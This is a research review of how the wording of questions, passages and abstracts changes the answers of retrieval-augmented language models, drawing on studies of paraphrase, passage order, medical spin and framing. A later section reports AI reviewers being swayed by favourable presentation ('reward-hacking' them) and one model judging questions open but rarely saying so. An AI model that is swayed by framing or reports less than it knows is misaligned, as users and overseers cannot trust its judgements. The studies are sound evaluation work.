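Experiments that rewrite passages keep the question fixed, but people ask for the same fact in different words. One person might type "Does lartovane prevent strokes?" and another "is lartovane any good for stroke risk". If they get different answers, the search may have found different passages, or the model may have responded to the question's wording. The wording of the passages may also have affected the answers, because two passages about the same trial rarely describe it in the same words.

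### Separating the causes

One can write a RAG system's answer as

y = M(q, R(q))

where q is the question, R(q) is the ordered list of passages that the search returns, and M is the model. The question appears twice in the formula. Rewording it can change the passages as well as the question that the model reads, so a difference between two users' answers doesn't reveal its cause.

An experimenter can isolate the effect of the question's wording by searching once, then giving the model the same passages with several versions of the question. To isolate the effect of the choice of passages, the experimenter keeps the question and changes the retriever, the program that finds the passages. To isolate the effect of their order, the experimenter keeps the question and shuffles a fixed set of passages.

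*Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026) compared four versions of one small retriever, trained on texts that differed in where the answers appeared. The language model, instructions, document collection and passage order stayed the same. An index of how much the model's accuracy depended on the answer's position in its source text was 0.448 with the most position-biased retriever and 0.104 with one trained on a balanced mix. Only the retrieved passages differed, so they must have caused the change. But passages differ in both facts and wording, and this design can't separate the effects of the two.

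### Questions that find different documents

Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, measured how often rewording changes the search results. They started from a measure of unstable answers called ambiguity:

α = (1/n) Σₖ maxᵢ,ⱼ 1[G(pᵢ(xₖ)) ≠ G(pⱼ(xₖ))]

Here xₖ is one of n questions, pᵢ and pⱼ are two ways of presenting it, and G gives the model's answer. A question counts as ambiguous if at least two versions of it produce different answers. Ambiguity over retrieved documents is the share of questions for which at least two versions retrieve different documents.

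One study made ten paraphrases of each test item with a small paraphrasing model, searched Wikipedia by matching words, and tested 16 open models released between 2021 and 2024. In one of its tests, Wiki-FACTOR, the model chooses the true continuation of a short text. In that test, the retrieved document varied across paraphrases for 24 to 29 percent of the items a model consistently answered correctly, 42 to 46 percent of those it consistently got wrong, and 69 to 75 percent of those with unstable answers.

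One item concerned a bar owner named Tarracino, who retired in 1989. Without a search, Llama 3 8B mostly chose a continuation that gave the year as 1992. With a search, some paraphrases of the item retrieved a document with the right year and others did not, so the probability that two paraphrases would get the same answer fell from 0.82 to 0.45.

The pattern almost disappeared on FEVER, a collection of claims to label true or false. There the document varied for 80 to 92 percent of items with stable correct answers and 88 to 95 percent of items with unstable answers. Evidently a model can often give the same answer from a different document. The Wiki-FACTOR result is also only a correlation, and vague text could explain it because such text is hard both to search for and to complete. Ganesh and colleagues did not check that the paraphrases kept the original meaning, so some of the instability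 may come from paraphrases that changed it.

Cao, Bhandari and colleagues (2025), in *Out of Style*, measured how much changes to a question's wording reduce accuracy. They took 5,000 questions from each of four collections and had GPT-4o-mini make them less formal, harder to read or more polite. They also added typos, or translated the questions into Afrikaans and back. They then tested the original and altered questions with two retrievers and nine open models of up to 72 billion parameters.

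Changing the question lowered recall, which measures how well the top five passages cover the answer. The average relative drop was 19.6 percent after translation, 18.5 percent with typos and 6.5 percent with added politeness. The largest relative drop, 40.4 percent, was for informal questions with a retriever named Contriever, whose recall fell from 0.25 to about 0.15. The other retriever, ModernBERT, lost 15.6 percent on the same questions. Many of the missing passages were still retrieved but ranked lower. Typos reduced Contriever's recall by 22.2 percent in the top five but by 12.0 percent in the top 100.

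On PopQA, a collection of questions about people, places and works, the reworded questions lowered accuracy by an average of 22.5 percent with retrieval and 10.8 percent without it. The search therefore probably caused much of the drop with retrieval.

Some of these drops overstate the effect of wording. Translation turned the ship "HMS Blankney" into "HMS Blankey", and the human checkers accepted up to two changed characters in a name. Users do misspell names, but a question with the wrong name is not a strict paraphrase. The size of the drop can also depend on the scoring method. On informal questions from MS MARCO, a collection of Bing queries, Qwen2.5-72B's score fell by 20.7 percent when a program looked for the accepted answer's exact words, but by 4.1 percent when a language model judged the answers. On PopQA, the two methods gave similar drops of 10.7 and 11.8 percent.

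Perçin, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level*, tested the parts of the system separately, using three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Typos made closed-book answers much worse, but the models mostly recovered when given only correct documents, especially if typos affected just a tenth of the words. Vaguer questions lowered accuracy even when the models had the correct documents. However, in some of these questions, "artist" replaced a word like "rapper", which changes what the user is asking for.

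### When the model decides whether to search

In adaptive RAG, a system searches only when the model seems to need help, so the question's wording can determine whether it retrieves any passages. In *How You Ask Matters!*, Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues (2026) took 500 questions from each of six collections and used machines to write six variants of each question. Twelve people also wrote two new versions of 600 of the questions.

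For a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, human rewrites of a question reversed the decision to search in up to 55 percent of cases, depending on the collection. That figure counts a question if either of its two rewrites reversed the decision, and it includes any reversals that would have happened on a rerun of the original question.

Spelling errors in the questions also lowered accuracy. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions need several linked facts, the Qwen model planning its own searches scored 63.4 percent with the original questions and 50.6 percent with the misspelled ones. Some of the errors were severe, and few people would type a question that began "Who is ght childer ar the directer". But in a second test, with Contriever as the retriever, human rewrites lowered accuracy by a similar amount, from 59.2 percent to 43.4 percent, compared with 45.8 percent for spelling errors.

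On the same collection, the number of searches for a variant also differed from the number for the original by 78 to 88 percent on average.

### Different questions with the same documents

Hamman, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards*, tested paraphrases of the same questions under two retrieval conditions. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the paraphrases, and Llama 3.1 8B answered five per question with random sampling turned off. In one condition, it answered each paraphrase using five passages retrieved for that paraphrase. In the other, it used the passages retrieved for the original question every time. A judging model then decided whether pairs of answers conveyed the same information.

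On the trivia collection TriviaQA, the answers agreed 77.8 percent of the time when each paraphrase had its own search and 88.5 percent when the passages were fixed. The passage sets for two paraphrases overlapped by an average of 32.5 percent (shared passages divided by distinct passages in both sets), or roughly two or three shared passages out of five.

Fixing the passages therefore removed about half of the disagreement on TriviaQA and between a quarter and two-fifths on the other five collections. The rest came from the model's response to the question's wording, a larger share than the results on retrieval alone would suggest. Paraphrasing barely changed average accuracy, with or without fixed passages.

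In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether slanting a medical question changes a model's answer when the documents stay the same. They built 6,614 pairs of patient questions about treatments covered by Cochrane reviews, which are systematic summaries of medical trials. One question in a pair might be "How effective is X for Y?" and the other "How ineffective is X for Y?" Each model received the same trial abstracts with both questions, so retrieval could not explain any difference in its answers.

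The researchers tested eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash classified the outcome given in each answer as higher, lower, the same or uncertain with the treatment relative to the comparison. The researchers also asked the positive question twice to measure how much the answers varied between runs.

When the same question was asked twice, the two answers agreed 76.2 percent of the time. Answers to questions slanted in opposite directions agreed 72.0 percent of the time, so the slant raised the disagreement rate by 4.2 points, from 23.8 to 28.0 percent. Without the repeated questions, a reader could have attributed all of the disagreement to the wording. Some of the disagreements may be mild, such as a change from "same" to "uncertain".

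The difference was clearly larger than chance would produce, and agreement fell for every model. Most of the paired questions should have received the same verdict, since a patient's hopes or a friend's bad experience can't alter the result of a trial. This is less clear for the few pairs that request different evidence, with one question asking for studies that show a treatment is good and the other for studies that show it is harmful.

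Opposite slants lowered agreement by 7.7 points in scripted four-turn conversations, compared with 3.0 points for single questions. The simulated patient first asked about effectiveness, then cited a friend and online testimonials, and finally accepted or rejected the treatment. The model's earlier answers stayed in the input, so a small difference in the first turn could grow. Plain language made no detectable difference to the effect, though in real use it might change which documents the search finds.

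### Training a model to answer paraphrases alike

Hamman and colleagues also tried to train the inconsistency away. For each question they took n = 6 paraphrases and had the model generate g = 4 answers to each. They rewarded every answer according to its average similarity to the answers given to the other paraphrases:

rᵢⱼ = [1 / ((n − 1)g)] · Σᵤ≠ᵢ Σₘ sim(oᵢⱼ, oᵤₘ)

Here oᵢⱼ is the j-th answer to paraphrase i, and sim measures how many words or short phrases two answers share. To save computing time, they compared each answer with only a random sample of the others. Training then made answers with above-average rewards more likely. For questions with short answers, they added a reward for matching the correct answer.

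On TriviaQA, agreement rose from 77.8 to 91.3 percent when each paraphrase had its own search, and from 88.5 to 93.0 percent with fixed passages. The model had therefore learned to give the same answer even from different passages. The share of exactly correct answers rose from 56 to 77 percent.

The reward for correctness accounts for part of that improvement. On a smaller model, Qwen2.5 3B, agreement reached 75.0 percent when training rewarded only correctness, 79.0 percent when it rewarded only similarity, and 81.8 percent when it rewarded both. For questions that need long answers, the researchers used no correct answers. Agreement rose from 62.8 to 72.7 percent on ELI5, a set of requests for simple explanations, and from 53.2 to 59.3 percent on Natural Questions. Judged accuracy rose by four points on ELI5 and fell by two on Natural Questions.

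High agreement, like a high robustness rate, doesn't mean the answers are good. On MuSiQue, a collection of hard multi-step questions, the trained model's answers agreed 72.3 percent of the time, but only 23 percent were exactly correct.

### How many passages, and in what order

A benchmark from Bloomberg and the University of Michigan tested 11 models on the same 1,500 questions while varying the number and order of the passages (Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*). Each question came with between 5 and 100 passages from Wikipedia, in the search's ranking order, in reverse order or in random order.

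They defined three scores. The no-degradation rate is the share of cases in which the answer with passages is at least as good as the closed-book answer. Retrieval size robustness is the share in which adding passages gives a result at least as good as every smaller number did. The score for order averages the following quantity over all questions and numbers of passages:

1 − 2σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the answer's correctness across the three orders. If all three answers are right or all are wrong, the quantity is 1. If one differs from the other two, it is about 0.06.

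All 11 models scored above 80 percent on all three measures, and GPT-4o and o3-mini exceeded 90 percent. An order score of 90 percent means that one order gave a different result in about 11 percent of cases, and a score of 80 percent means about 21 percent of cases.

Average accuracy changed little with the order of the passages and usually rose as the models received more of them, but the models still did worse on some individual questions. Mistral Large, for example, did worse with passages than without them on about 14 percent of the questions. Choosing the best of the three orders for each question would have raised accuracy well above that of any single order. Part of that gain may be luck, because the best of three attempts usually beats one attempt even when the input is identical.

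Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-RAG*, report much worse results for order. They gave Llama 3 8B five passages, one of which contained the answer, and rearranged the other four. Reordering could produce a wrong answer for 50.8 percent of 1,000 questions when the passage with the answer came first, and for 84.4 percent when it came last. They then trained the model to prefer its most common correct answer across different orders, which reduced these figures to 28.3 and 73.0 percent.

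Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, doubt that position matters much in practice. In one test, they moved a relevant passage among four others that were unlikely to mislead the model. Qwen2.5 7B scored lowest, at 79.0 percent, when the relevant passage was second, and highest, at 82.7 percent, when it was last. Across all their controlled tests, position changed accuracy by up to five points.

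The next experiment used the top five passages from real searches. It compared the search's order, the reverse, a random shuffle and two orders designed around the positions that each model used best. No order was significantly better or worse than the shuffle. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, scored between 74.3 and 75.5 percent across the five orders.

Their explanation is that a good search also ranks misleading passages highly. They told a model to decline if an irrelevant passage didn't contain the answer, and measured how distracting the passage was by the probability that the model would answer from it anyway. With dense search, more than 60 percent of questions had at least one highly distracting passage in the top ten. Moving the top-ranked passages to the positions the model uses best therefore increases the influence of both relevant and misleading passages.

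### Why order can matter for a question but not on average

Cuconasu and colleagues compared average accuracy between orders, where gains and losses cancel out. Zhang and colleagues instead looked for orders that produced a wrong answer, and trying more orders makes one easier to find.

If one of five passages stays in a fixed position, the other four can be arranged in 24 orders. Suppose each order had an independent 3 percent chance of producing a wrong answer. Average accuracy would be 97 percent, but about 52 percent of questions would be answered wrongly in at least one order. With a 10 percent chance, that share would be about 92 percent. In practice, errors in different orders aren't independent, but the example shows how a small average effect can coexist with a large worst-case figure.

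*Stable-RAG* reports both patterns. A single random shuffle of the passages lowered the accuracy of the six existing methods it tested by 0.6 to 5.7 points. One of those methods, RetRobust, lost 3.8 points on Natural Questions, although reordering could produce a wrong answer for 88.9 percent of questions when the passage containing the answer came last. The two figures come from different retrievers, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

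The studies disagree about which position is best. The last position was the best for Qwen2.5 7B and one of the worst for Llama 3 8B, so a rule such as "put the best passage last" may not carry over to other models. The small average differences matter most for choosing a default order, but the instability of individual answers matters more if the same customer must get the same answer after the index and ranking have changed.

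### Comparing these effects with rewording a passage

| What changed | What stayed fixed | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage wording (the SURE tests) | Question and choice of passage | Llama 3.1 8B | 13.6% of answers switched between right and wrong |
| Passage order (Cao and colleagues) | Question and set of passages | 11 models | At most about 14% switched between two orders, or 7% for GPT-4o and o3-mini |
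| Question wording (Hamman and colleagues) | Passages | Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% of answer pairs disagreed |
| Question wording, with a new search (Hamman and colleagues) | Model and document collection | Llama 3.1 8B | 22.2% of answer pairs disagreed |
| Slant of the question (Yun and colleagues) | Passages | Eight models | 28.0% of verdict pairs disagreed, against 23.8% on reruns |

The figures for order are the benchmark's scores, converted to show how often two orderings of the same passages gave different results. On this evidence, reordering passages and rewording them change a similar share of answers. The comparison is rough, because the order tests used 5 to 100 passages and the SURE tests used one.

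Disagreement between answers includes every flip between right and wrong, as well as cases where two wrong answers differ. If the judging model made no mistakes, the flip rate for reworded questions with fixed passages was therefore at most 11.5 percent. Letting each paraphrase run its own search added 10.7 points to the disagreement, nearly doubling it.

The closest comparison of average accuracy uses Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions. Paraphrasing the retrieved pages changed the model's accuracy by 0.2 points. In *Out of Style*, making the questions informal lowered accuracy by about 5.5 points, and making them polite lowered it by about 1.8. However, *Out of Style* ran a new search with the reworded questions and scored the answers by matching strings, which can exaggerate a loss. The experiment with paraphrased pages also guaranteed that the answer was present.

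Ambiguity and the failure rates in *Stable-RAG* don't belong in the table because both rise with the number of versions tried. A figure from ten paraphrases or 24 orders will be higher than one from a single pair, even if the model is equally stable.

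## Favourable wording of the same trial results

People who write real documents often have a stake in the answer, unlike the programs that reworded passages in the earlier experiments. In medicine, "spin" means reporting that makes a treatment look more beneficial than the results show. It is easiest to identify when a trial fails on its primary outcome, the measure its investigators chose in advance to judge the treatment. The investigators can write an abstract that sounds like a success even if the difference between the groups isn't statistically significant, meaning that chance could plausibly have produced it.

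Suppose a new trial of lartovane has deaths as its primary outcome and finds no significant difference. The abstract could report only accurate figures and still leave out the deaths, lead with a fall in blood pressure and conclude that lartovane offers meaningful benefits.

Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster (2026), in *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models*, describe other forms of spin, such as implying a cause that the data don't support or extending a result to patients unlike those in the trial. They cite audits that found spin in 47 to 71 percent of abstracts of trials that failed to confirm their hypothesis, depending on the field. A RAG system for medical questions is likely to retrieve many such abstracts, since the full papers are often behind paywalls. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*,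 had a language model grade the strength of each paper's main claim in the abstract and in the discussion. The claim was usually stronger in the abstract, except in the social sciences and humanities.

### Cancer abstracts with and without spin

Boutron, Altman and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results*, measured how much spin affects expert readers. They chose 30 published abstracts of cancer trials that had a non-significant primary outcome and spin in the abstract's conclusion, and wrote a second version of each without the spin. The spun versions were the published abstracts, so they are realistic examples.

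The readers were 300 clinicians who had published trials, run them or reviewed grant applications. Each read one abstract, and half of them got a version with spin. The ASCO Post's *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome* gives their average scores on five questions, each answered on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Question | Without spin | With spin | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would the treatment benefit patients? | 2.9 | 3.6 | 0.71 |
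| How rigorous was the study? | 5.1 | 4.5 | −0.59 |
| How important is the study? | 4.9 | 4.6 | −0.38 |
| Do you want to read the full paper? | 4.3 | 5.1 | 0.77 |
| Would another trial be interesting? | 4.2 | 4.8 | 0.64 |

The differences for benefit, rigour and interest in the full paper were statistically significant. The 95 percent confidence interval for benefit ran from 0.07 to 1.35, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate. The lower scores for rigour suggest that some clinicians noticed a problem, even though spin raised the average benefit rating.

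### The same abstracts given to 22 models

A 2025 experiment repeated the test with 22 language models (cited in Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues, 2026, *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin*). Seven were commercial, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Eight were general-purpose open models, and seven were open models with extra medical training. The researchers gave each model an abstract and one of the clinicians' five questions, and told it to reply with only a score. They turned random sampling off.

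For each model they fitted a regression of this form:

benefit score = b₀ + b₁ × spin

Spin is 1 for an abstract with spin and 0 for one without. Because it is the only predictor, b₁ is the average score for abstracts with spin minus the average for those without. This difference was 0.71 for the clinicians. For the models, it averaged 3.38 and ranged from 1.24 for BioMedGPT 7B to 6.05 for AlpaCare 7B.

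Every model's benefit rating rose more than the clinicians' did. BioMedGPT's rise falls within the clinicians' confidence interval, but the other 21 are above its upper limit. Medical training didn't help, as the seven models that had it showed an average rise of 3.4 points. Size didn't reliably help either, since spin raised the ratings of the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 by 4.40 points and those of the 8-billion-parameter version by 2.20. Spin also affected most models' answers to the other questions more than it affected the clinicians', though only slightly more for rigour.

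Some of the gap may come from how models and people use a ten-point scale. Clinicians who distrust abstracts in general will give both versions low scores, leaving little room for a difference. A model that readily gives one abstract a 7 and another a 3 will show a larger effect. The clinicians were also experts in clinical research, so ordinary readers might have been easier to sway.

Because thirty pairs from one branch of medicine are a small sample, the researchers ran a second test with 150 spun abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research. GPT-4o wrote the neutral versions. The benefit rating rose by an average of 1.99 points, less than in the first test. The researchers suspect the effect shrank because a model had written the neutral versions. GPT-4o may, for example, have left in some of the spin. No clinicians rated these abstracts, so the second test can't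 show whether the models were more easily swayed than people.

### Recognising spin without allowing for it

The researchers also gave the models a definition of spin and asked them whether each abstract contained it. On the cancer abstracts, average accuracy was 0.67 and the best model reached 0.97. Guessing would have scored 0.5, and a few models did no better because they gave the same answer every time. On the second set, average accuracy fell to 0.60.

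Perlis (2025), in *Characterizing Spin in Psychiatric Clinical Research Literature Using Large Language Models*, got a better result from GPT-4 Turbo by listing the types of spin in the prompt. The model judged each of the 60 cancer abstracts four times and was right 95.8 percent of the time. It identified every abstract with spin and wrongly flagged 9 percent of those without it.

Yet models that could recognise spin were still influenced by it. Six of the 22 models detected spin with more than 80 percent accuracy, but it generally raised their benefit ratings by more than it raised the clinicians'. This is probably because the benefit question didn't mention spin and allowed only a number as the answer. A model that can compare a conclusion with the results above it may not do so unless the prompt calls for it. Recognising spin also can't supply a result that the abstract omits, such as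 the primary outcome.

Much newer models show a similar gap on another task. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) tested whether models would tell a researcher that a question was still open. When asked directly, GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98 percent of 40 open questions to be unstudied, but it said so plainly in only 8 percent of its ordinary answers. Among 22 models given the same papers, the more capable ones tended to judge more accurately but also to have larger gaps between what they judged and what they reported. So better detection in later models wouldn't by itself show that spin affects them less.

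### Two prompts that reduced the effect

The researchers tested two remedies in the 22-model experiment. In the first, they told the model whether the abstract contained spin before asking about the benefit. They tried this with the correct label and with the model's own earlier label. In the second, they asked the model to decide whether there was spin and then rate the benefit in the same reply. The table shows how much spin still raised the benefit ratings of the cancer treatments.

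| Model | No remedy | Given the correct label | Given its own label | Detects spin, then rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 22 models | 3.38 | 1.94 | 2.59 | 1.14 |
| GPT-4o | 3.13 | 1.27 | 1.93 | 0.90 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.50 | 1.27 | 1.63 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 2.50 | 1.07 | 1.23 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 4.40 | 3.97 | 4.10 | 2.10 |
| Med42 70B | 4.83 | 3.70 | 4.50 | 3.60 |
| AlpaCare 7B | 6.05 | 1.60 | 4.33 | −1.29 |

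Detecting and rating together removed about two-thirds of the average effect, although the effect was still larger in 17 of the 22 models than in the clinicians. This combination worked less well on the second set of abstracts, where providing the correct label worked best, cutting the effect from 1.99 to 1.05. Providing a model's own label made no difference (2.00), probably because those labels were so often wrong.

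All these prompts also told the model to be more sceptical of any abstract with spin. A model could follow that instruction by lowering its rating of every abstract it had labelled as spun, without reading the results more carefully. AlpaCare's negative figure looks like an overcorrection of this kind, since the model rated the treatments higher in the neutral versions. Because every cancer trial in the set had failed on its primary outcome, the experiment can't show whether the same warning would make a model undervalue a treatment that works.

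### Plain-language summaries of spun abstracts

Users more often ask a RAG system to explain a study than to score it. The researchers had all 22 models rewrite the cancer abstracts as summaries a fifth grader could understand. Three models (GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenBioLLM 70B) then read only the summaries and rated the benefit. Ratings were 2.47 to 4.32 points higher, depending on the rating model, when the summary came from an abstract with spin. On the second set, the differences were 0.80 to 1.70 points.

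For example, OpenBioLLM wrote two summaries of a trial in 359 patients with brain tumours. Both stated that the treatment had slowed the cancer in the brain but hadn't helped patients live longer or stay independent for longer. The summary of the spun abstract ended with the lower risk of the tumours returning. The other mentioned side effects and ended by concluding that, for most outcomes, the treatment was no better than observation. The first summary could leave a reader more hopeful than the second.

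The size of the effect is hard to interpret because the judges were sensitive to spin. When the same three models rated the original abstracts, spin raised their scores by 2.50 to 4.40 points, almost exactly the same range as for the summaries. This suggests that the summaries passed on most of the spin without adding much, at least as these judges measured it, but the researchers say it is unclear whether summarising amplifies spin. No human readers rated the summaries, and people might react less strongly than the judges did.

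### How much of the effect is wording

In the experiment, models rated a treatment more highly after reading the spun version of an abstract. The two versions can contain different facts, so the choice of words may not have caused the whole difference.

The researchers print excerpts from one pair, about adding "intervention A" to colposcopy, an examination of the cervix. The spun version reports that among women with mildly abnormal test results, the combination detected disease in 14.4 percent, compared with 11.4 percent for colposcopy alone. The neutral version instead gives the result for all the women, 21.8 percent against 19.9 percent, a difference that was not significant. GPT-4o Mini scored the benefit at 7 from the spun version and 3 from the neutral one.

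A careful reader who saw only the first version might also have rated the treatment higher, because the excerpt omits the overall result. The excerpt's one warning sign is that its p-value of 0.035 comes from a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in only one direction. The usual two-sided test would have given about 0.07. By the definitions used earlier, this pair is an example of emphasis framing with omissions on both sides, and is far from a strict paraphrase.

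Spin generally often involves omission. At least four of the seven examples that The ASCO Post lists from the clinicians' experiment involve leaving out or incompletely reporting something, such as the primary outcome or the safety data. Only one, "linguistic spin", concerns wording alone.

A trial with Japanese doctors came closer to isolating the effect of the conclusion. In *Physician characteristics associated with proper assessment of overstated conclusions in research abstracts* (2019), Tsujimoto, Aoki and colleagues gave 567 primary care doctors abstracts with or without an overstated conclusion. They added the missing information wherever an abstract failed to report the primary outcome properly. The overstated conclusions then had no significant effect on how well the doctors thought the treatments worked, and the doctors rated those conclusions about one point less valid. The doctors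 and abstracts differed from those in the cancer experiment, but the result suggests that missing results cause much of the misjudgement.

Language models also seem to judge a trial better when they can see its main result. Koechli and colleagues asked three OpenAI models whether each of 250 cancer trials had met its primary outcome. The best model, o1, was right 92 percent of the time when given only the abstract's conclusion and 97 percent when given the title and full abstract. It judged ten failed trials successful from the conclusion alone but got them right with the fuller text. Six of those ten conclusions left out the primary outcome. In two others, o1 had probably mistaken the standard treatment for the one under test, an error due more to unclear wording than to spin.

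This matters for RAG because the search may return the chunk with an abstract's conclusion but not the one with its results. The test also used a factual question that can be answered from the full abstract, whereas "would this benefit patients?" requires a judgement. A model could answer the first question correctly and still give too favourable an answer to the second.

In the 22-model experiment, models gave more favourable ratings when authors had both chosen favourable words and selected favourable facts, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of wording alone. To separate the two effects, an experimenter would have to keep every result in both versions and change only the conclusion or the adjectives.

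### Evidence from newer models

No published study appears to have repeated the benefit-rating experiment on models released in 2025 or 2026. Most recent work on spin is about detecting it, often with older models. For example, Ajdovec and colleagues tested whether open models of up to 8 billion parameters could tell if a trial's reported outcome matched its planned one. A vote among three models was right for 90 percent of 2,496 pairs of outcomes, but always answering "different" would have been right for about 79 percent.

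The nearest test on newer models is in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite 120 submissions to a machine-learning conference. They changed one aspect of the presentation at a time, once in each direction, and were told to preserve the methods, reported values and findings. Five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, then reviewed the papers.

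Putting more emphasis on favourable comparisons in the results raised the overall score by an average of 0.29 points, and putting less emphasis on them lowered it by 0.30. The largest average rise for any combination of rewriter, reviewer and instructions was 0.93. More sophisticated vocabulary and sentence structure had almost no effect (0.02 points), so the reviewers were evidently responding to how the evidence and claims were presented. Instructions to review strictly lowered scores by 1.36 points on average but didn't consistently make the reviewers less sensitive to presentation.

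The rewriters could also change tables, captions and the order of the material, and automatic checks protected only items such as citations, equations and code, so these papers weren't strict paraphrases either. The scores were also for whole papers, not for answers to questions about one finding. The study still makes it unlikely that sensitivity to favourable presentation disappeared with the models of 2024.

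### Gains, losses and relative risks

Gain and loss wording is a cleaner test because the two versions can be logically equivalent. Wang and Redelmeier (2024), in *Cognitive biases and artificial intelligence*, gave models short clinical cases designed to trigger well-known errors in human judgement. Petrova (2025), in *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*, reports that GPT-4 recommended lung cancer surgery in 75 percent of replies when the case gave survival figures and 12 percent when it gave mortality figures. That gap of 63 percentage points compares with 34 for physicians in earlier research. Gemini 1.0 Pro did not show this effect. The figures were part of the case description, much as they would be in a retrieved passage. Both models are now several generations old.

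In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 240 decisions about health, money, careers and legal disputes. A prompt might mention a 60 percent chance that a treatment would lead to a good outcome, or a 40 percent chance that it would not. The model had to answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain".

The recommendation changed in 32.4 percent of comparisons. It almost never switched between "yes" and "no" (0.6 percent). In the most common change, the model was uncertain when the prompt gave the chance of success and answered "no" when the prompt gave the chance of failure. GPT-4o mini changed its recommendation 63 percent of the time, GPT-5 33 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 23 percent. In a smaller test with three of the models, the recommendation differed 7 percent of the time when the same prompt was rerun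 and 34 percent of the time when the wording changed, so rerun variation explains only a small part of the effect.

In that test, stating both probabilities in the prompt cut the rate of changed recommendations to 6.7 percent, about the same as on reruns. Telling the model to ignore whether the outcome was phrased positively or negatively worked less well, leaving the rate at 22.8 percent.

Here, though, the probability was in the user's own message. Someone who writes about the chance of failure may be worried, so a more cautious reply could be reasonable. The same ambiguity arises when patients slant their questions, as in the experiment by Yun and colleagues. A model can't infer the user's wishes from the wording of a retrieved passage, so that wording wouldn't justify a different reply in the same way.

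*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) tests a setting a little closer to retrieval. The models could read cards with more information about each option before deciding, and the extra information rarely removed the effect of gain or loss wording. But the experiment compared gain and loss versions of the decision itself, and the cards were additional reading. The paper also cites work in which reasoning models were largely unaffected by such wording when choosing between gambles, so the effect depends on the model and the task.

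Stating a result as a relative rather than an absolute risk has a well-documented effect on people. *A methodological survey of the analysis, reporting and interpretation* reports that clinicians are more inclined to prescribe a drug described as halving the risk of death than one described as lowering it from 2 percent to 1 percent, though both descriptions can refer to the same result.

No published experiment appears to have given language models retrieved passages that differ only in whether they state relative or absolute risk, or only in whether they use gain or loss wording. How strongly models respond to either change is unknown. Stating both probabilities should be an easy remedy for gain and loss wording, because a program can calculate a 40 percent chance of failure from a 60 percent chance of success. With relative risk, as in the lartovane example, the system would have to find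 the starting risk in another source.

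## Certainty, tone and named sources in a single passage

The spun abstracts differed from the neutral ones in both facts and wording. Other experiments keep the claim the same and change only how certain the writer sounds, the tone, or the authority cited. Most have no search step. Depending on the experiment, the model judges a text, estimates a probability before and after reading a sentence, or answers a question.

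How a model should respond to the same wording can depend on its task. Suppose a passage reports that lartovane "may have lowered" the risk of stroke. A model estimating the chance that the drug works should be less confident because of "may". A model reporting the trial's finding should keep the "may". A model rating how clearly the passage is written has no reason to react to the word.

### Nineteen ways to assert a false fact

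*It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Wastl and colleagues, 2026) sorts ways of expressing a belief into 19 types along four dimensions. The last two columns list the types that persuaded models significantly more or less than chance would predict.

| Dimension | What varies | Example | More persuasive | Less persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form | The grammatical shape of the claim | "Remember that London is the capital of France." | Commands, suppositions | Counterfactuals, questions |
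| Evidentiality | Where the claim comes from | "According to the World Factbook, the capital of France is London." | Appeals to authority | Reports of another person's belief |
| Epistemic stance | How certain the speaker is | "The capital of France might be London." | None | Weak certainty |
| Tone | The style of the language | "The sovereign capital of the French Republic is London." | Formal, emotional, child-directed | None |

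They took 3,462 facts, replaced each answer with a wrong one of the same kind, and put each false claim into all 19 wordings. After reading one sentence, a model answered two yes-or-no questions, such as whether London is the capital of France and whether Paris is. It counted as following the sentence only if it accepted the false answer and rejected the true one. Du and colleagues left out facts that the model had not known beforehand. Their measure was

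context-following rate = C / (C + M)

where C is the number of cases in which the model followed the sentence and M the number in which it kept to its memory.

The 18 models were open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, with 1 to 30 billion parameters. The researchers dropped two that got too few of the facts right, leaving 16. They tested whether each wording's average rank across the models differed from what random shuffling would give. A rank test shows which wordings persuade more consistently, but not how many percentage points separate them. Larger Llama and Gemma models followed the false sentences less often than smaller ones.

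Some of these results reflect what the sentences mean. "If Berlin weren't the capital of Germany, London would be the capital of France" doesn't assert that London is France's capital, so a model that still answers Paris has interpreted it correctly. "My brother believes the capital of France is London" can be true even though the brother is wrong. And a model that accepts London after "Suppose London is the capital of France" may just be following the instruction.

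Hedging a claim with "might" made models less likely to accept it, while adding "definitely" had no significant effect. But the experiment used only false claims that the models could already identify as false, so it can't show whether hedging also makes models reject true claims too often.

### Hedges and hearsay

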